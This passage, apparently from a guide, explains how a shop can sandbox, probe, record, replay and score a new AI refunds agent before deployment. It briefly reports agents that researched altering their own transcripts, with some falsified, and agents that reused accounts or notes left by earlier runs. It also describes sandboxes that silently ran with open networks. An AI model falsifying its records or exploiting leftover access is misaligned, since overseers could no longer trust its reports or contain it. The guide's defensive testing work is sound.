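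Invented details can also match real ones. One of Anthropic's incidents began because a fictional company in the exercise had the same name as an active website. The shop should therefore give its test customers email addresses at example.com, a domain that internet standards reserve for examples, because other made-up addresses might belong to somebody.

The refunds agent's payment tool moves money and its email tool sends messages to customers. These actions can't be undone, so both tools need substitutes. The dummy payment tool accepts the same requests as the real one and returns replies in the same format. It also keeps a ledger, so that after a £60 refund the next lookup shows £60 less to refund. The ledger lets testers see when the agent pays a refund twice, which a dummy that always returned "success" would hide.

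*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs to a computer system on stand-ins before applying them. When a language model applied its repairs directly, they degraded 25.6 per cent of the services that had been healthy. With a trial run first, and a rule that sent risky repairs to a person, the figure fell to 5.2 per cent. Each trial added about 8 seconds. The rule sent 35 per cent of cases to people, so the improvement was not due to the stand-ins alone. The experiment covered only one application and five kinds of fault.

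Cai and colleagues also concede that a repair aimed at the wrong service can look safe in the trial. The shop has the same problem because its dummy tool will accept a refund to the wrong customer, so someone has to compare the ledger with the right answer for each case. Judging how closely such stand-ins predict live behaviour requires evidence from both test and live settings.

The shop logs the agent's complete trajectory at the gateway and at the tools, outside the agent's container, so the agent cannot alter the record. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained some small falsification. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

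A refunds agent has less reason to forge anything, but it may mistakenly report a payment that never went through. Ordinary bugs can also corrupt a record. For example, an early version of Amazon's service could occasionally report a failed command as successful. The shop can compare the agent's transcript with the payment tool's ledger if it keeps both.

The logs are cheap to store but take a lot of work to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The shop can begin with simple rules that run during the test, such as stopping a run if the agent tries to connect to anything except the gateway and its tools.

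**Reset.** After each case, the shop deletes the container and starts another from the same saved image. Reusing a container would save some start-up time, but Yan and colleagues found that restoring the code folder leaves other changes behind, such as installed packages, altered settings and background processes. They built a check that compares a used sandbox with a recorded baseline. On one set of programming tasks, 8 of 64,199 checks showed that a fresh sandbox was needed, but on another set 23.7 per cent did. The check also misses anything outside the baseline. In their replays of recorded workloads, creating new sandboxes on demand used the least computing capacity.

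Starting a new container resets only part of the test environment. The order database, the payment ledger, the test mailbox and the agent's saved memory are outside the container, so each must be reset separately. Agents in AISI's test found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left on a public website, and OpenAI's agents read notes left in the package service. Cancelled runs can also leave sandboxes behind. In an Amazon stress test, 5,904 sandboxes remained after the programs that had requested them gave up, and disappeared only when the whole job closed. A leftover refunds agent could write a payment into the next case's ledger, so the shop's test program should confirm that each sandbox has been deleted before starting the next case.

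### Testing the sandbox before the candidate enters

A sandbox can be missing while everything appears normal. GitLab's sandbox depends on a program called Anthropic Sandbox Runtime. If that program was absent or could not create the sandbox, the flow ran anyway, without network rules, which GitLab describes as a graceful fallback that keeps flows running. Anyone who looked only at the result would have seen a successful job, because the only sign of the problem was a warning in the job's log.

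A later setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", makes the job fail instead. It's the right choice for testing an untrusted agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent is sandboxed. The setting checks whether the sandbox program is present, and a project that supplies its own software image controls what the check finds. GitLab therefore also advises restricting the network from outside the job, for example with a firewall on the host machine.

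A sandbox's label can misstate its network access. Yan and colleagues tested six Amazon sandboxes marked as having no outgoing access, and all six reached the internet. Other versions of the software could apply the label, but only a modified version installed the blocking rules. The service now rejects the label unless it also installs the rules.

The remedy is to run a harmless probe in the candidate's place. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a guide on Google's developer forum, gives a short program that looks for signs that it is running inside the intended sandbox. Amazon's probe tests outgoing access directly and compares the processor and memory limits, user identity, time limit and time zone with the declared settings. A direct test is better evidence, since a program can be inside the right kind of sandbox and still have an open network. The shop's probe could cover the following:

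| Probe | Required result |
|---|---|
| Connect to a public website the shop controls | Fails, and the log shows the attempt |
| Open a connection to the live payment system, without sending a request | Fails |
| Fetch credentials from the cloud metadata address | Fails |
| Call the agent's tools from an unrelated container | The tools reject the call |
| Call the model through the gateway | Succeeds |
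| Look up a test order and refund it | Succeeds, and the ledger shows one payment |
| Save a file and a memory note, then reset | Both are gone |
| Start a run with the isolation software switched off | The run stops before the agent starts |

The connections that should work need testing as well. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a fault that June, when new projects with the default settings could not start flows because the sandbox blocked a type of connection they needed. If the shop's gateway blocked a connection the refunds agent needed, refunds would fail in the test and the shop might reject a sound agent.

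The test cases need checking too. Before training, Yan and colleagues confirm that each programming task accepts its known solution and rejects an empty one. Two tasks from a widely used benchmark accepted an empty solution. The shop can run the same kind of check with two small scripts, one that makes the correct refund in each case and one that does nothing. The first should pass every case, and the second should pass only the cases where the right decision is to pay nothing and leave the customer's request alone.

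This trial also reveals cases that nobody can solve, which are worth removing given how OpenAI's and AISI's agents responded to them. A deliberately unsolvable case can be worth including once the isolation has passed its own tests. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, to see what a model does when it is stuck. The shop could use a refund request for an order that is missing from the database, where the agent should pass the case to staff.

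The shop should repeat all the probes whenever it changes the container image, the network rules or the gateway. The outgoing-connection probe takes seconds, so it can run at the start of every case, and the test program should start the agent only if the probe fails to connect.

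## Replaying recorded runs through the new component

Once the probes show that the sandbox contains the refunds agent, the shop can try the agent on past cases. *Replay* means running all or part of an agent again with recorded results in place of live ones. It lets the tester use real complaints without involving customers, and it can reproduce a failure that might otherwise take weeks to recur.

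Most of the variation in a run enters at *boundaries*, the points where the agent calls a model, calls a tool, sends a message to a peer or decides where work goes next. The code between boundaries mostly gives the same output for the same input. A tester who records everything that crosses the boundaries can later choose which crossings to replay and which to run afresh.

### What to record

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool for recording agent runs and replaying them as tests. Whenever a run crosses a boundary, the tool saves the input, the output, the model version and the sampling settings in a record that nobody can change. It names each record after the boundary and adds a count, so the third model call in a loop is labelled agent[3]. For the shop's payment tool, a record would hold the order number, the amount and the tool's reply.

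The recorder should save each request exactly as the agent sent it. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, found that his logs showed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, a setting that makes a model's output less random. But the requests had left the setting out, so those runs used the provider's default. The logs also did not distinguish a model's own decisions from defaults, such as "quarantine", that the program filled in when it could not find a valid decision in the reply. If the shop's software turned unreadable replies into "pass to staff", the refunds agent would look cautious when it had failed to answer.

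The record also needs the documents the agent used. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, save identifiers for the passages that entered the model's context, not for everything it could have searched. An identifier doesn't preserve the original text if the document later changes, so the shop should also keep a copy of the returns policy as it read on the day of the run.

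The order of events is harder to record when agents run on different machines, because their clocks may not match. In *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a system that records agent runs as evidence for auditors, each record lists the earlier records it depends on. Without such references, the replay tool has to infer the order. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) replays agent sessions to measure how much traffic a model server can carry. Its tool links two model calls if the later one contains the earlier one's output, and otherwise links the later one to the nearest earlier call that had already finished. If the refunds agent sends two lookups at once, this fallback could attach a decision to the wrong lookup.

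A recording copies customers' messages and sometimes passwords, so redaction should happen before anything is written to disk. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested a redaction scanner by planting 14 types of credential in recorded runs. After a repair to its rules, the scanner removed all 14 and left nine harmless decoys alone. But a scanner detects only the formats its rules cover, and the signed report with each recording certifies only what the scanner found.

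Redaction can also remove evidence that testers need. Suppose the agent mistakenly uses an order number as the refund amount, and the redactor has replaced every order number with asterisks. The tester would see an absurd refund but couldn't tell where the amount came from. The shop could mask names and addresses but keep order numbers, which don't identify anyone without the order database.

Recording takes little time or storage. Chawla and Koul measured a median of 23 microseconds per crossing and at most 1.44 kilobytes of storage. With a small model running on a laptop, they could not detect any effect on how long a call took. The shop can therefore record every run.

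### What a recording misses

A recording made at a boundary holds the inputs and outputs, so replay is faithful only if the output depends on the recorded input alone. Reading a clock or a database breaks this condition. Suppose the shop replays March complaints in October, and the agent's code reads today's date directly. Every return would look months too late for the 30-day limit, and even an agent that works correctly would refuse them all. To prevent this, developers can treat the clock as another boundary and record its readings for replay.

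Developers can also forget to mark a boundary. In Chawla and Koul's tool, an unmarked call runs live during the replay, which is another reason to replay inside the sandbox. The tool also does not capture parallel tool calls, and it cannot yet reproduce a recorded exception at a boundary that it serves from the record. A payment time-out recorded in production would therefore not recur as a time-out. This makes the tool unsuitable for testing the double payment, which needs a deliberately caused failure.

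The tool stops the replay if the agent crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than in the recorded run. It does not detect that two different calls have swapped places if the counts stay the same.

Missing calls are especially hard to notice because the remaining record can look consistent. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) tested this on 48 runs of agents that reconciled invented accounts. Deleting the first recorded call from every run left the measured agreement between runs at a perfect 1.0. A check for the names of required tools flagged 24 of the 48 damaged records. Comparing them with a second record, made as each tool finished, flagged all 48. However, both records came from the same process and tool code, so one bug could have damaged both.

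Vispute and Kadam make the second record more independent by wrapping each tool server in a small program that logs requests and responses where the agent cannot alter them. They then compare this log with the agent's own account. The shop's gateway logs and payment ledger can serve the same purpose.

### Four kinds of replay

The shop can get recordings from two sources. The first is the script's old cases, whose complaints and order records give the refunds agent facts to reason about. These cases contain no model calls, because the script never used a model. The second source is the refunds agent itself, which the shop has to record working in the sandbox before it can replay the agent's own calls.

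| Kind of replay | What comes from the record | What runs afresh | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | The result at every boundary | Only the code between boundaries | Does the surrounding code still handle this case in the same way? |
| Recorded tool results, new model | Tool results and peers' replies | The model | Given the same facts, what does the new model or prompt decide? |
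| Cut-point replay | The boundaries the tester selects | All the others | Does this change stop a known failure? |
| Restored environment | The state before a chosen step | Everything from that step on | How might the run have ended if the agent had acted differently? |

**Full replay** is the most repeatable kind. Chawla and Koul replayed their recorded runs 20 times, with identical results and no model calls. Full replay is suited to testing a change to the code that turns a model's reply into a payment request. It can't test a new prompt, because it returns the old model reply regardless of the prompt.

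A replay can still call live tools. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's test of ten scenarios, the default replay mode took every model reply from the record but sent tool calls to the live environment. Only two of the ten tool-using workloads finished. If a tool's recorded effects exceed what the tester allows, the system replaces the tool with a harmless stub. *NovaFabric* (2026), a later description of the system, lists results from tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools, as also coming from the record. Before replaying a refund, the shop should check what its own replay software does with the payment tool.

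**Replaying recorded tool results to a new model** is the natural test when an operator swaps the model or rewrites the prompt. Vispute and Kadam call this mock replay. In their example, an agent investigates a database outage, and a newer model then receives the tool results the old model got. A report compares the two models' conclusions at each step and their final diagnoses. The shop could give a new model the recorded reply "return: label issued" and see whether it waits for the parcel or pays at once.

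The shop should score both model versions against the correct refund, not just check whether they agree, because the old model may have been wrong. Vispute and Kadam planned a trial on 50 recorded incidents but reported no results, so it is still unknown how often the method catches a harmful model change.

The method also depends on the new model making the same requests as the recorded run. Khatchadourian warns that a fixed list of responses is not enough when an agent may make different requests. If the new model first requests the customer's earlier refunds and the replay tool returns the first result on the list, a delivery status, the rest of the run is meaningless. The replay tool should match each request by tool name and arguments, and follow a stated rule when nothing matches.

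**Cut-point replay** lets the tester choose where the live part begins. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, do something similar with hand-written replies. In their test of a driver-assistance agent at BMW, scripted replies stand in for the model during a vehicle check, and the real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres. The test checks that the agent booked the right appointment for the right reason, regardless of wording. They warn that a test which mocks every interacting part reveals little about how the parts interact. They report that the method helped their developers, but give no measurements of the benefit.

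### The refund incident

Chawla and Koul start from recorded failures instead of scripts. In one of their six incidents, an agent issues a refund sized to the order's identifier. With invented figures, a customer complains about order 4821 and the model asks the payment tool to refund £4,821. The fix is a flat cap in the tool's code, which refuses any refund above a set sum. The test of that fix goes as follows:

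1. The replay returns the first model reply from the record, including the request for £4,821.
2. The payment tool runs live, with its new code, on that request.
3. The second model call also runs live and responds to whatever the tool returned.
4. The test passes if the cap stopped the payment.

The old tool fails this test, while the capped tool and a version with only harmless rewording of the fix both pass. Chawla and Koul got the correct result for all three versions on each of the six incidents. The other five incidents were an invoice in the wrong currency, a sum of money read as a number of shares, an email sent to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and a deleted production file.

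For comparison, they ran tests that used recorded responses at every boundary. The old code, the fix and the harmless rewording all failed. The payment tool never ran, so the tests returned the recorded refund whether or not the new code had a cap.

A second experiment checked whether the tests would notice if someone later damaged the fix. Chawla and Koul generated 192 altered versions of the six repaired tools, each with one small change, such as "greater than" becoming "greater than or equal to". The results were:

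- The cut-point tests caught 51.
- Another 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignore, such as a status label, and still blocked the unsafe action.
- The remaining 110 behaved just like the fix on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them.

The tests that served everything from the record caught none. The 51 included every altered version that let the recorded unsafe action through, and this result matters most for preventing a repeat of the incident.

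Replaying the refund of £4,821 on order 4821 can miss faults that would allow similar mistakes. If somebody accidentally changes the refund cap from £500 to £900, the cap still blocks that refund and the test still passes. A flat cap is also a weak fix. If the agent again used the order number as the refund amount, a £500 cap would let it refund £312 for a £60 coat on order 312. The shop's own rule, which limits each refund to what the customer paid, would block that payment. Both rules block the refund on order 4821, though, so replaying it can't show which one is in place. The shop also needs cases adapted from the recording, with amounts just above and just below each limit.

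The study is a small demonstration. It used fixed code to simulate model calls, and every run had three steps, a model call, a tool call and another model call, with no loops, retries or routing between agents. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together, so the six-out-of-six result can't be used to estimate how many faults the method would find elsewhere.

All six fixes changed a tool's code. If the shop changes the model instead, the live part has to begin at the first model call, and the new model may never generate the request for £4,821. A better model that generated a request for the correct £60 would fail the test, because there would be no excessive payment for the cap to block. For a model change, the shop should check the ledger for any payment above what the customer paid.

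### When the candidate leaves the record

A *divergence* is the point at which a candidate acts differently from the record. The recorded results from then on may no longer apply, because they came from actions that the candidate did not take.

Long runs make divergence likely even when each step usually matches. Suppose the candidate agrees with the record at each step with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the other steps. The chance that it stays on the record for 20 steps is

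0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If the new component has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing with the record at each step, independently of the other steps, a 50-step run has an 8 per cent chance of matching the record throughout. With 99 per cent agreement per step, a 20-step run has an 82 per cent chance.

Real steps are not independent, since one early choice can determine several later ones. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. The ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. The runs split at the second step on about half the questions with Llama 3.1 70B, but on only 4 to 6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

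*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) also found that runs split early. Across 1,140 runs of six models, about 60 per cent of first differences came in the first two steps. But the tasks averaged only two or three tool calls, which left little room for later differences. Neither study used the newest models, so the shop should measure its own agent's rate.

The comparison needs a baseline, because an unchanged agent also diverges from its recorded runs. If a new prompt diverges on 30 of 100 cases, and the old prompt diverges on 28 when rerun, the new prompt has probably had little effect. Both versions need the same number of reruns, because more reruns give an agent more chances to diverge. In Khatchadourian's example, an agent makes one decision 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. The probability that all its runs agree is 73 per cent for three runs but only 43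 per cent for eight.

The rate also depends on what the tester compares. In Khatchadourian's data-repair task, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every run for 84 per cent of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26 per cent. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that alerts a person, a difference that a tester comparing only final decisions would miss.

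Comparing every character would be too strict, so the shop can ignore the order of fields in a request and the phrasing of an email, but require an exact match on tool names, order numbers and amounts. Yagubyan found that differences in the sequence of tools predicted whether a run was correct, but differences in arguments did not. Arguments still matter for payments, since in the refund incident the agent called the right tool but got one argument wrong.

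### After a divergence

If the new version of the refunds agent asks the order-lookup agent for the customer's earlier refunds, which the old version never did, the recording will not contain a reply.

The easiest response is to stop the replay and score the run up to that point. A reviewer can then judge whether the extra lookup was sensible, but not whether the customer would have got the right amount of money. The shop also has to count the stopped runs, because reporting only on completed ones would leave out the cases in which the new agent behaved differently from the old one, which are where the change mattered. Statistical methods can sometimes correct for the logs having come from another agent, if certain conditions are met.

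If the extra lookup is deliberate, the team can flag the case and record it again. Chawla and Koul's tool prompts this by raising an error when the number of crossings changes. Somebody should read the new run before it replaces the old one, because a team that re-records automatically whenever a test breaks will eventually save a fault as the expected behaviour.

The shop could also simulate the missing reply. Its sandbox database can supply the reply if it holds the customer's history as of the day of the complaint. A language model could generate a plausible reply instead, but the rest of the run would then rely on some made-up details about the customer.

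Some replay tools force the candidate to follow the recorded path. Gretz and colleagues reuse the recorded tool results and, where a turn offers exactly one of the recorded functions, make the model call it. In their replays, the tools called at each turn matched the recording with a score of 0.87 to 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 when the agents repeated the tasks live. The load was also steadier. At the 95th percentile, replayed sessions used at most 1.18 times the recorded input, while live repeats used up to 4.98 times as much.

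This is sensible for measuring a server's capacity, because the aim is to repeat the same load. But it would be a badly misleading test of the refunds agent's judgement. An agent that would otherwise pay before looking up the order would be forced to do the lookup first, so it would look careful.

### Branching from a restored state

The remaining option is to restore the whole environment to its state just before the divergence and let the run continue live. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. To restore the state before a given step, the program repeats every earlier action from the beginning and checks that each tool result matches the record byte for byte. It then executes a different action at the chosen step, and the same agent continues from there.

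The system tests how well models diagnose failures. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action, and the agent then continues five times from that point. The share of continuations that succeed can overstate how much the replacement helped, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt without help.

Canale and Soulis therefore add a control. They restore the same state, execute the agent's *original* action and again let it continue five times with fresh model outputs. The effect of the replacement is

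effect = (successes after the new action / 5) − (successes after the original action / 5)

In one failed run, the agent had paid several refunds for late delivery but had not sent the customer a complete email. Several models proposed a better email at step 43. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five after the original, an effect of +80 percentage points. Another model proposed a different refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the original, an effect of −60 points. Someone could therefore have reported a 60 per cent success rate by restarting the run at step 42 without changing anything.

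Canale and Soulis restarted each of the benchmark's 62 failed runs at a random step with the agent's own action, and 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded. They had already excluded failures from which the agent often recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action. The best of 13 diagnosing models reached 55.8 per cent, which was 51.3 points above its control.

The shop can adapt this control to compare two versions of the refunds agent. It restores the state just after the reply "return: label issued", then runs each version five times from that point. Comparing the new version only with the single recorded failure would credit it for successes that were due to chance.

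Five runs of each version are too few to tell which does better on a single case. If both versions succeed half the time, their scores will differ by 40 percentage points or more in about a third of comparisons. The shop has to average over many cases, and even with 62, Canale and Soulis had a margin of error of about ten points either way. Most of the failures they studied came from one small model, and they tested only one simulated environment.

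Restoring the state is also harder in the shop's system than in theirs, where tools always return the same result for the same request. The shop's order-lookup agent is a language model, so rerunning it might produce a different message. The shop would have to insert the recorded message into the refunds agent's history, and restore the order database, the payment ledger and each agent's memory to the same moment. Ready-made tools may not do all of this yet. *NovaFabric* lists an experimental mode for changing one step and continuing the run from there, but only a changed model reply reaches the rerun agent. A changed tool result alters only the saved output, so the shop could not use that mode to see how its refunds agent would respond to a different order record.

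## What runs recorded from other agents can show

The refunds agent has never served a customer, so it has no recordings of its own to replay. Its first test cases have to come from records of the script, the staff who decided the cases the script passed on, and the other agents that send messages about each refund. Researchers have also published runs of customer-service agents. These records can show what the refunds agent would do next in a situation that someone else reached, but they are weaker evidence of how its own cases would end.

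### Choosing the cases

Most logged refunds are easy. A uniform random sample keeps the usual mix of cases, which the shop needs to estimate how often the agent will go wrong. But if one refund in a hundred involves suspected fraud, a random sample of 400 will contain only about four such cases. The shop therefore adds past failures and rare cases where a mistake is expensive. The reviewer's log is a good source of failures because it lists the proposals the reviewer stopped.

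The shop then has to correct its estimates for this selection. Suppose it tests 300 cases without signs of fraud and 100 with them, and the agent gets 95 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second right. The pooled score is 89 per cent, but suspected fraud makes up 25 per cent of the test cases and only 1 per cent of the real work. Weighting the results by their real shares gives 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.70, or about 95 per cent. The agent still has to meet the separate requirement for suspected fraud in the pass criteria.

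Past failures alone are a poor guide to how often an agent will fail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random ChatGPT conversations with one OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. They used the replies to forecast whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparisons. Forecasts based on prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before were right in 7 of the same 13. The random conversations were less useful when rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, forecasts based on them were on average no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

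Published runs can fill gaps, but another company's refund rules may make its right answers wrong for the shop.

### Labelling decisions and keeping them current

A log records what somebody did, which may have been a mistake. For each decision, a person who knows the refund rules should list the acceptable and forbidden actions, using only what was on record at that moment. Judging a decision by its outcome can mislead. For example, if a member of staff paid a refund because of a postage label, that was a mistake even if the coat arrived a week later. When two experienced people disagree about a case, the shop should mark it as unclear and leave it out of the score.

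Several actions are often acceptable at the same step. The annotators for *OpenCUA* (2025), which tests agents that operate computers, listed more than one valid action for each step. *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, merges several recorded human runs of each task into a graph, and an agent passes if it reaches the end by any route.

Automated labelling is least reliable on the cases where the shop most needs help. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents a model-based judge of recorded runs that correctly judged 87 per cent of one test set but only 70 per cent of its hard subset. Such a judge can also use only what the recording kept. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends collecting some expert labels for every version being compared, for the same reason the shop calibrates its main grader.

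Labels also go out of date. If the shop shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14, refunding a coat returned on day 20 changes from right to wrong, so each label should include the version of the policy it was based on. Customers' messages change too. Williams and colleagues' forecasts missed the real rates by an average factor of 1.75 when they used recent conversations, and by 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The shop could sensibly draw a new random sample every month and keep the old failures, relabelling them where the rules have changed. Little research has been done on how often new samples are needed.

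### Scoring on reference trajectories

*Reference trajectories* are a fixed set of recorded runs on which a tester scores several agents to compare them. The candidate reads the recorded history up to some step, and the tester notes the probability the candidate gives to the next recorded action. The tester then adds that action and its recorded result to the history and moves to the next step, even if the candidate gave a different action a higher probability. The test doesn't run any tools, so it is safe and uses few resources.

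Suppose the order-lookup agent replied "return: label issued", and the next recorded action was to check with the courier. A candidate that gives this action a probability of 0.7 scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, while one that gives it 0.05 scores −3.0.

*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) uses these scores to compare whole agents. In the main experiment, 100 models with downloadable weights scored 500 recorded runs, a total of 10,388 steps. Two of the models had generated the runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Fujikawa and colleagues then subtracted each model's average score from its individual scores. If one model scores three steps at −1, −1 and −4, and another scores them at −3, −3 and −6, both sets become +1, +1 and −2. The second model rates all the recorded actions as less likely than the first does, but both rate the third action as less likely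 than the other two. The adjusted scores place each model on a map, where the distance between two models indicates how differently they would act.

One method predicts how often a model will succeed at 50 other household tasks by averaging the known success rates of the models nearest to it. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real success rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. The method also beat model size on a test of function calls (0.69 against 0.48), but it did much worse than model size on a set of web-page tasks (0.28 against 0.64).

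In the same experiment, a model's plain average score, which most testers would probably compute first, had a correlation of only 0.20 with success at the household tasks. The shop therefore can't rely on picking the candidate that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. It would also have trouble using the better method, which needs many other agents whose success rates in the same system are already known.

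The map is more useful for finding agents that behave alike. In ALFWorld, a model's action sequences were more similar to those of its five nearest neighbours on the map than to those of the five models closest to it in size or the five closest in success rate. If the shop had to replace the model inside a working agent, it could use the scores to pick the replacement likely to change the agent's behaviour least.

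### The gap between recorded histories and the candidate's own

A candidate that would have diverged from the record early on would never have reached the later situations in which the tester scores it.

Fujikawa and colleagues put this gap into their mathematics. Their target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence K between two agents' runs: take the runs that one agent produces, compute the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two agents give each run, and average. K is zero if the agents behave identically. If D is the distance on the map and T̄ the average number of steps in a recorded run, the estimate is

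K ≈ (T̄ / 2) D²

and its error, before sampling error, is at most

ε³ E[T] / 6 + λ T_max ε² / 2 + μ² / (2T̄)

Here ε is the largest difference between the log probabilities that the two agents give any action, E[T] is the expected length of the first agent's own runs, T_max is the length of the longest possible run, and μ is the average log ratio over the recorded runs. λ is the gap between the distribution of the recorded runs and that of the agents' own runs. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and can rise to 1 if they never overlap. The λ term grows with the length of the run, and adding more recordings from the same source does not reduce it. The tester cannot work out λ from the scores, because that would require knowing which situations the candidate reaches when it runs.

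The formula guarantees little for agents that differ a lot, so Fujikawa and colleagues also measured K directly by running eight models on 988 tasks. The map put the 28 pairs of models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But the typical estimate was about 7.5 times too high, whether they used 100 recorded runs or 3,200. The method can therefore suggest which of two candidates is more like the incumbent, but not how different either one is. The test was also favourable because the recordings included runs by all eight models, whereas the refunds agent would have contributed none. With recordings from only two of the models, and slightly different scoring, the correlation was 0.88.

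The map also covers changes to the software around a model. In published runs from a simulated airline's customer service, adding two parts at once, such as a memory search and a written plan, moved an agent on the map roughly as far and in the same direction as the sum of their separate moves predicted. In ALFWorld, that prediction was typically off by about as much as the whole move. An operator who changes two components at once should therefore test them together.

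### When action probabilities are unavailable

Many commercial models do not provide the probability of a given piece of text. The shop could instead sample the next action from such a model 20 times and count how often it matches the recorded action. If it matches 14 times, the estimated probability is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.1. This method works poorly for rare actions. If none of the 20 samples match, the true probability could be anything up to about 14 per cent, and the estimate of zero cannot be turned into a score because its logarithm is undefined.

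It is usually better to mark the chosen action against the labels. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) marks the type of action and the exact match separately. For the shop, these would be the right tool, and the right tool with the right amount. The paper leaves out steps where the model chooses an action that the benchmark does not support. Leaving them out is fair when comparing models in general, but the shop needs to know if the refunds agent lacks a tool that the job requires.

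*COGENT* (2026) measures how often an agent chooses any workable action separately from how often it chooses the recorded one. On 82 decisions with several workable options, two of its three agents chose a workable one 61 per cent of the time. To decide whether to admit an agent, the shop needs only this kind of figure, because it does not require the agent to choose the same workable action as the staff.

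### Estimating results from another agent's logs

All these scores concern single decisions. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate how often the candidate's cases would end well, using logs from another agent. It gives a logged run more weight if the candidate would have been more likely to produce it. For n runs, the basic estimate is

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ

where Rᵢ is the result of run i, such as 1 for a refund settled correctly and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the product, over all steps of the run, of

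p_new(action | history) / p_old(action | history)

The old probability belongs to the agent that made the log, and the new one to the candidate.

Suppose the refunds agent has been live for a year and the shop wants to replace it with a second version. When a return label exists but no parcel has arrived, the incumbent waits (action A) with probability 0.6 and pays at once (action B) with probability 0.4. The candidate waits with probability 0.9. Each logged A gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and each logged B gets 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If 90 per cent of the A cases and 50 per cent of the B cases end well, the incumbent's success rate is 74 per cent, and the estimate for the candidate is

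0.6 × 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.86

The shop gets this figure without letting the candidate near a customer.

This method becomes less reliable on longer runs because it multiplies the weights from each step. The mean squared weight for one step is 0.6 × 1.5² + 0.4 × 0.25² = 1.375. For 10 independent steps with the same probabilities, it is 1.375¹⁰, or about 24. A common rule of thumb divides the number of runs by this figure, so 1,000 logged runs give roughly as much information as 41 unweighted runs. Only about six of the 1,000 will have taken action A at every step, but each has a weight of 58, and together they contribute about a third of the estimate. With 20 steps, 1,000 logged runs would give less information than two unweighted runs.

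Language models make this worse. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, points out that an agent's actions are free text, so the old agent may have given almost no probability to the exact words the new one would write. Reasoning adds to the problem because two agents can word it differently and still make the same payment call. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) computes the logarithm of a similar product over complete responses, including the reasoning before each action. That is useful for measuring how far training has moved a model, but differences in wording would make such products vary wildly if used as weights. The shop could sort actions into a few classes, such as wait, pay, ask and escalate, but a "pay" class would treat a £60 payment the same as an £80 one.

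### What the logs must contain

Most importantly, the agent that made the log must sometimes have taken the actions that the candidate would take. Otherwise, the log has no results for those actions, and no weighting can supply them. The shop's script fails this condition because it always makes the same decision about the same order. Where the refunds agent would decide differently, the script's logs can't show what would happen, however many years they cover.

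In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) call such regions "audit blind spots". They add a limited number of test runs that target situations the candidate reaches often but the logs rarely cover. This improved their estimates in a grid puzzle, a simulated moon landing and a driving study based on real logs, though none of these used a language model. The shop can apply the idea by listing the cases where the agent and the script disagree and using its sandbox runs to test them.

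The estimate also requires the old agent's probabilities, which don't exist for the staff who handled the difficult refunds. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) deals with logs from unknown or mixed sources by training a model on them to generate runs that the new agent might have produced. The result depends on how realistic the generated runs are. The log must also include whatever influenced each decision. If staff refused some refunds because of phone calls that nobody wrote down, the estimate will be wrong for an agent that pays refunds in cases that look the same in the log. Finally, customers and tools must respond as they did when the log was made.

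The shop will seldom meet all these conditions. It also needs the method less than a hospital or a car maker would, because generating an agent's next action costs little. *Causal Judge Evaluation* notes that grading the output is usually the expensive part with language models. Weighting old logs makes most sense for short decisions whose results depend on real customers, such as whether to offer a partial refund, where the result is whether the customer complains again.

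### How borrowed runs mislead

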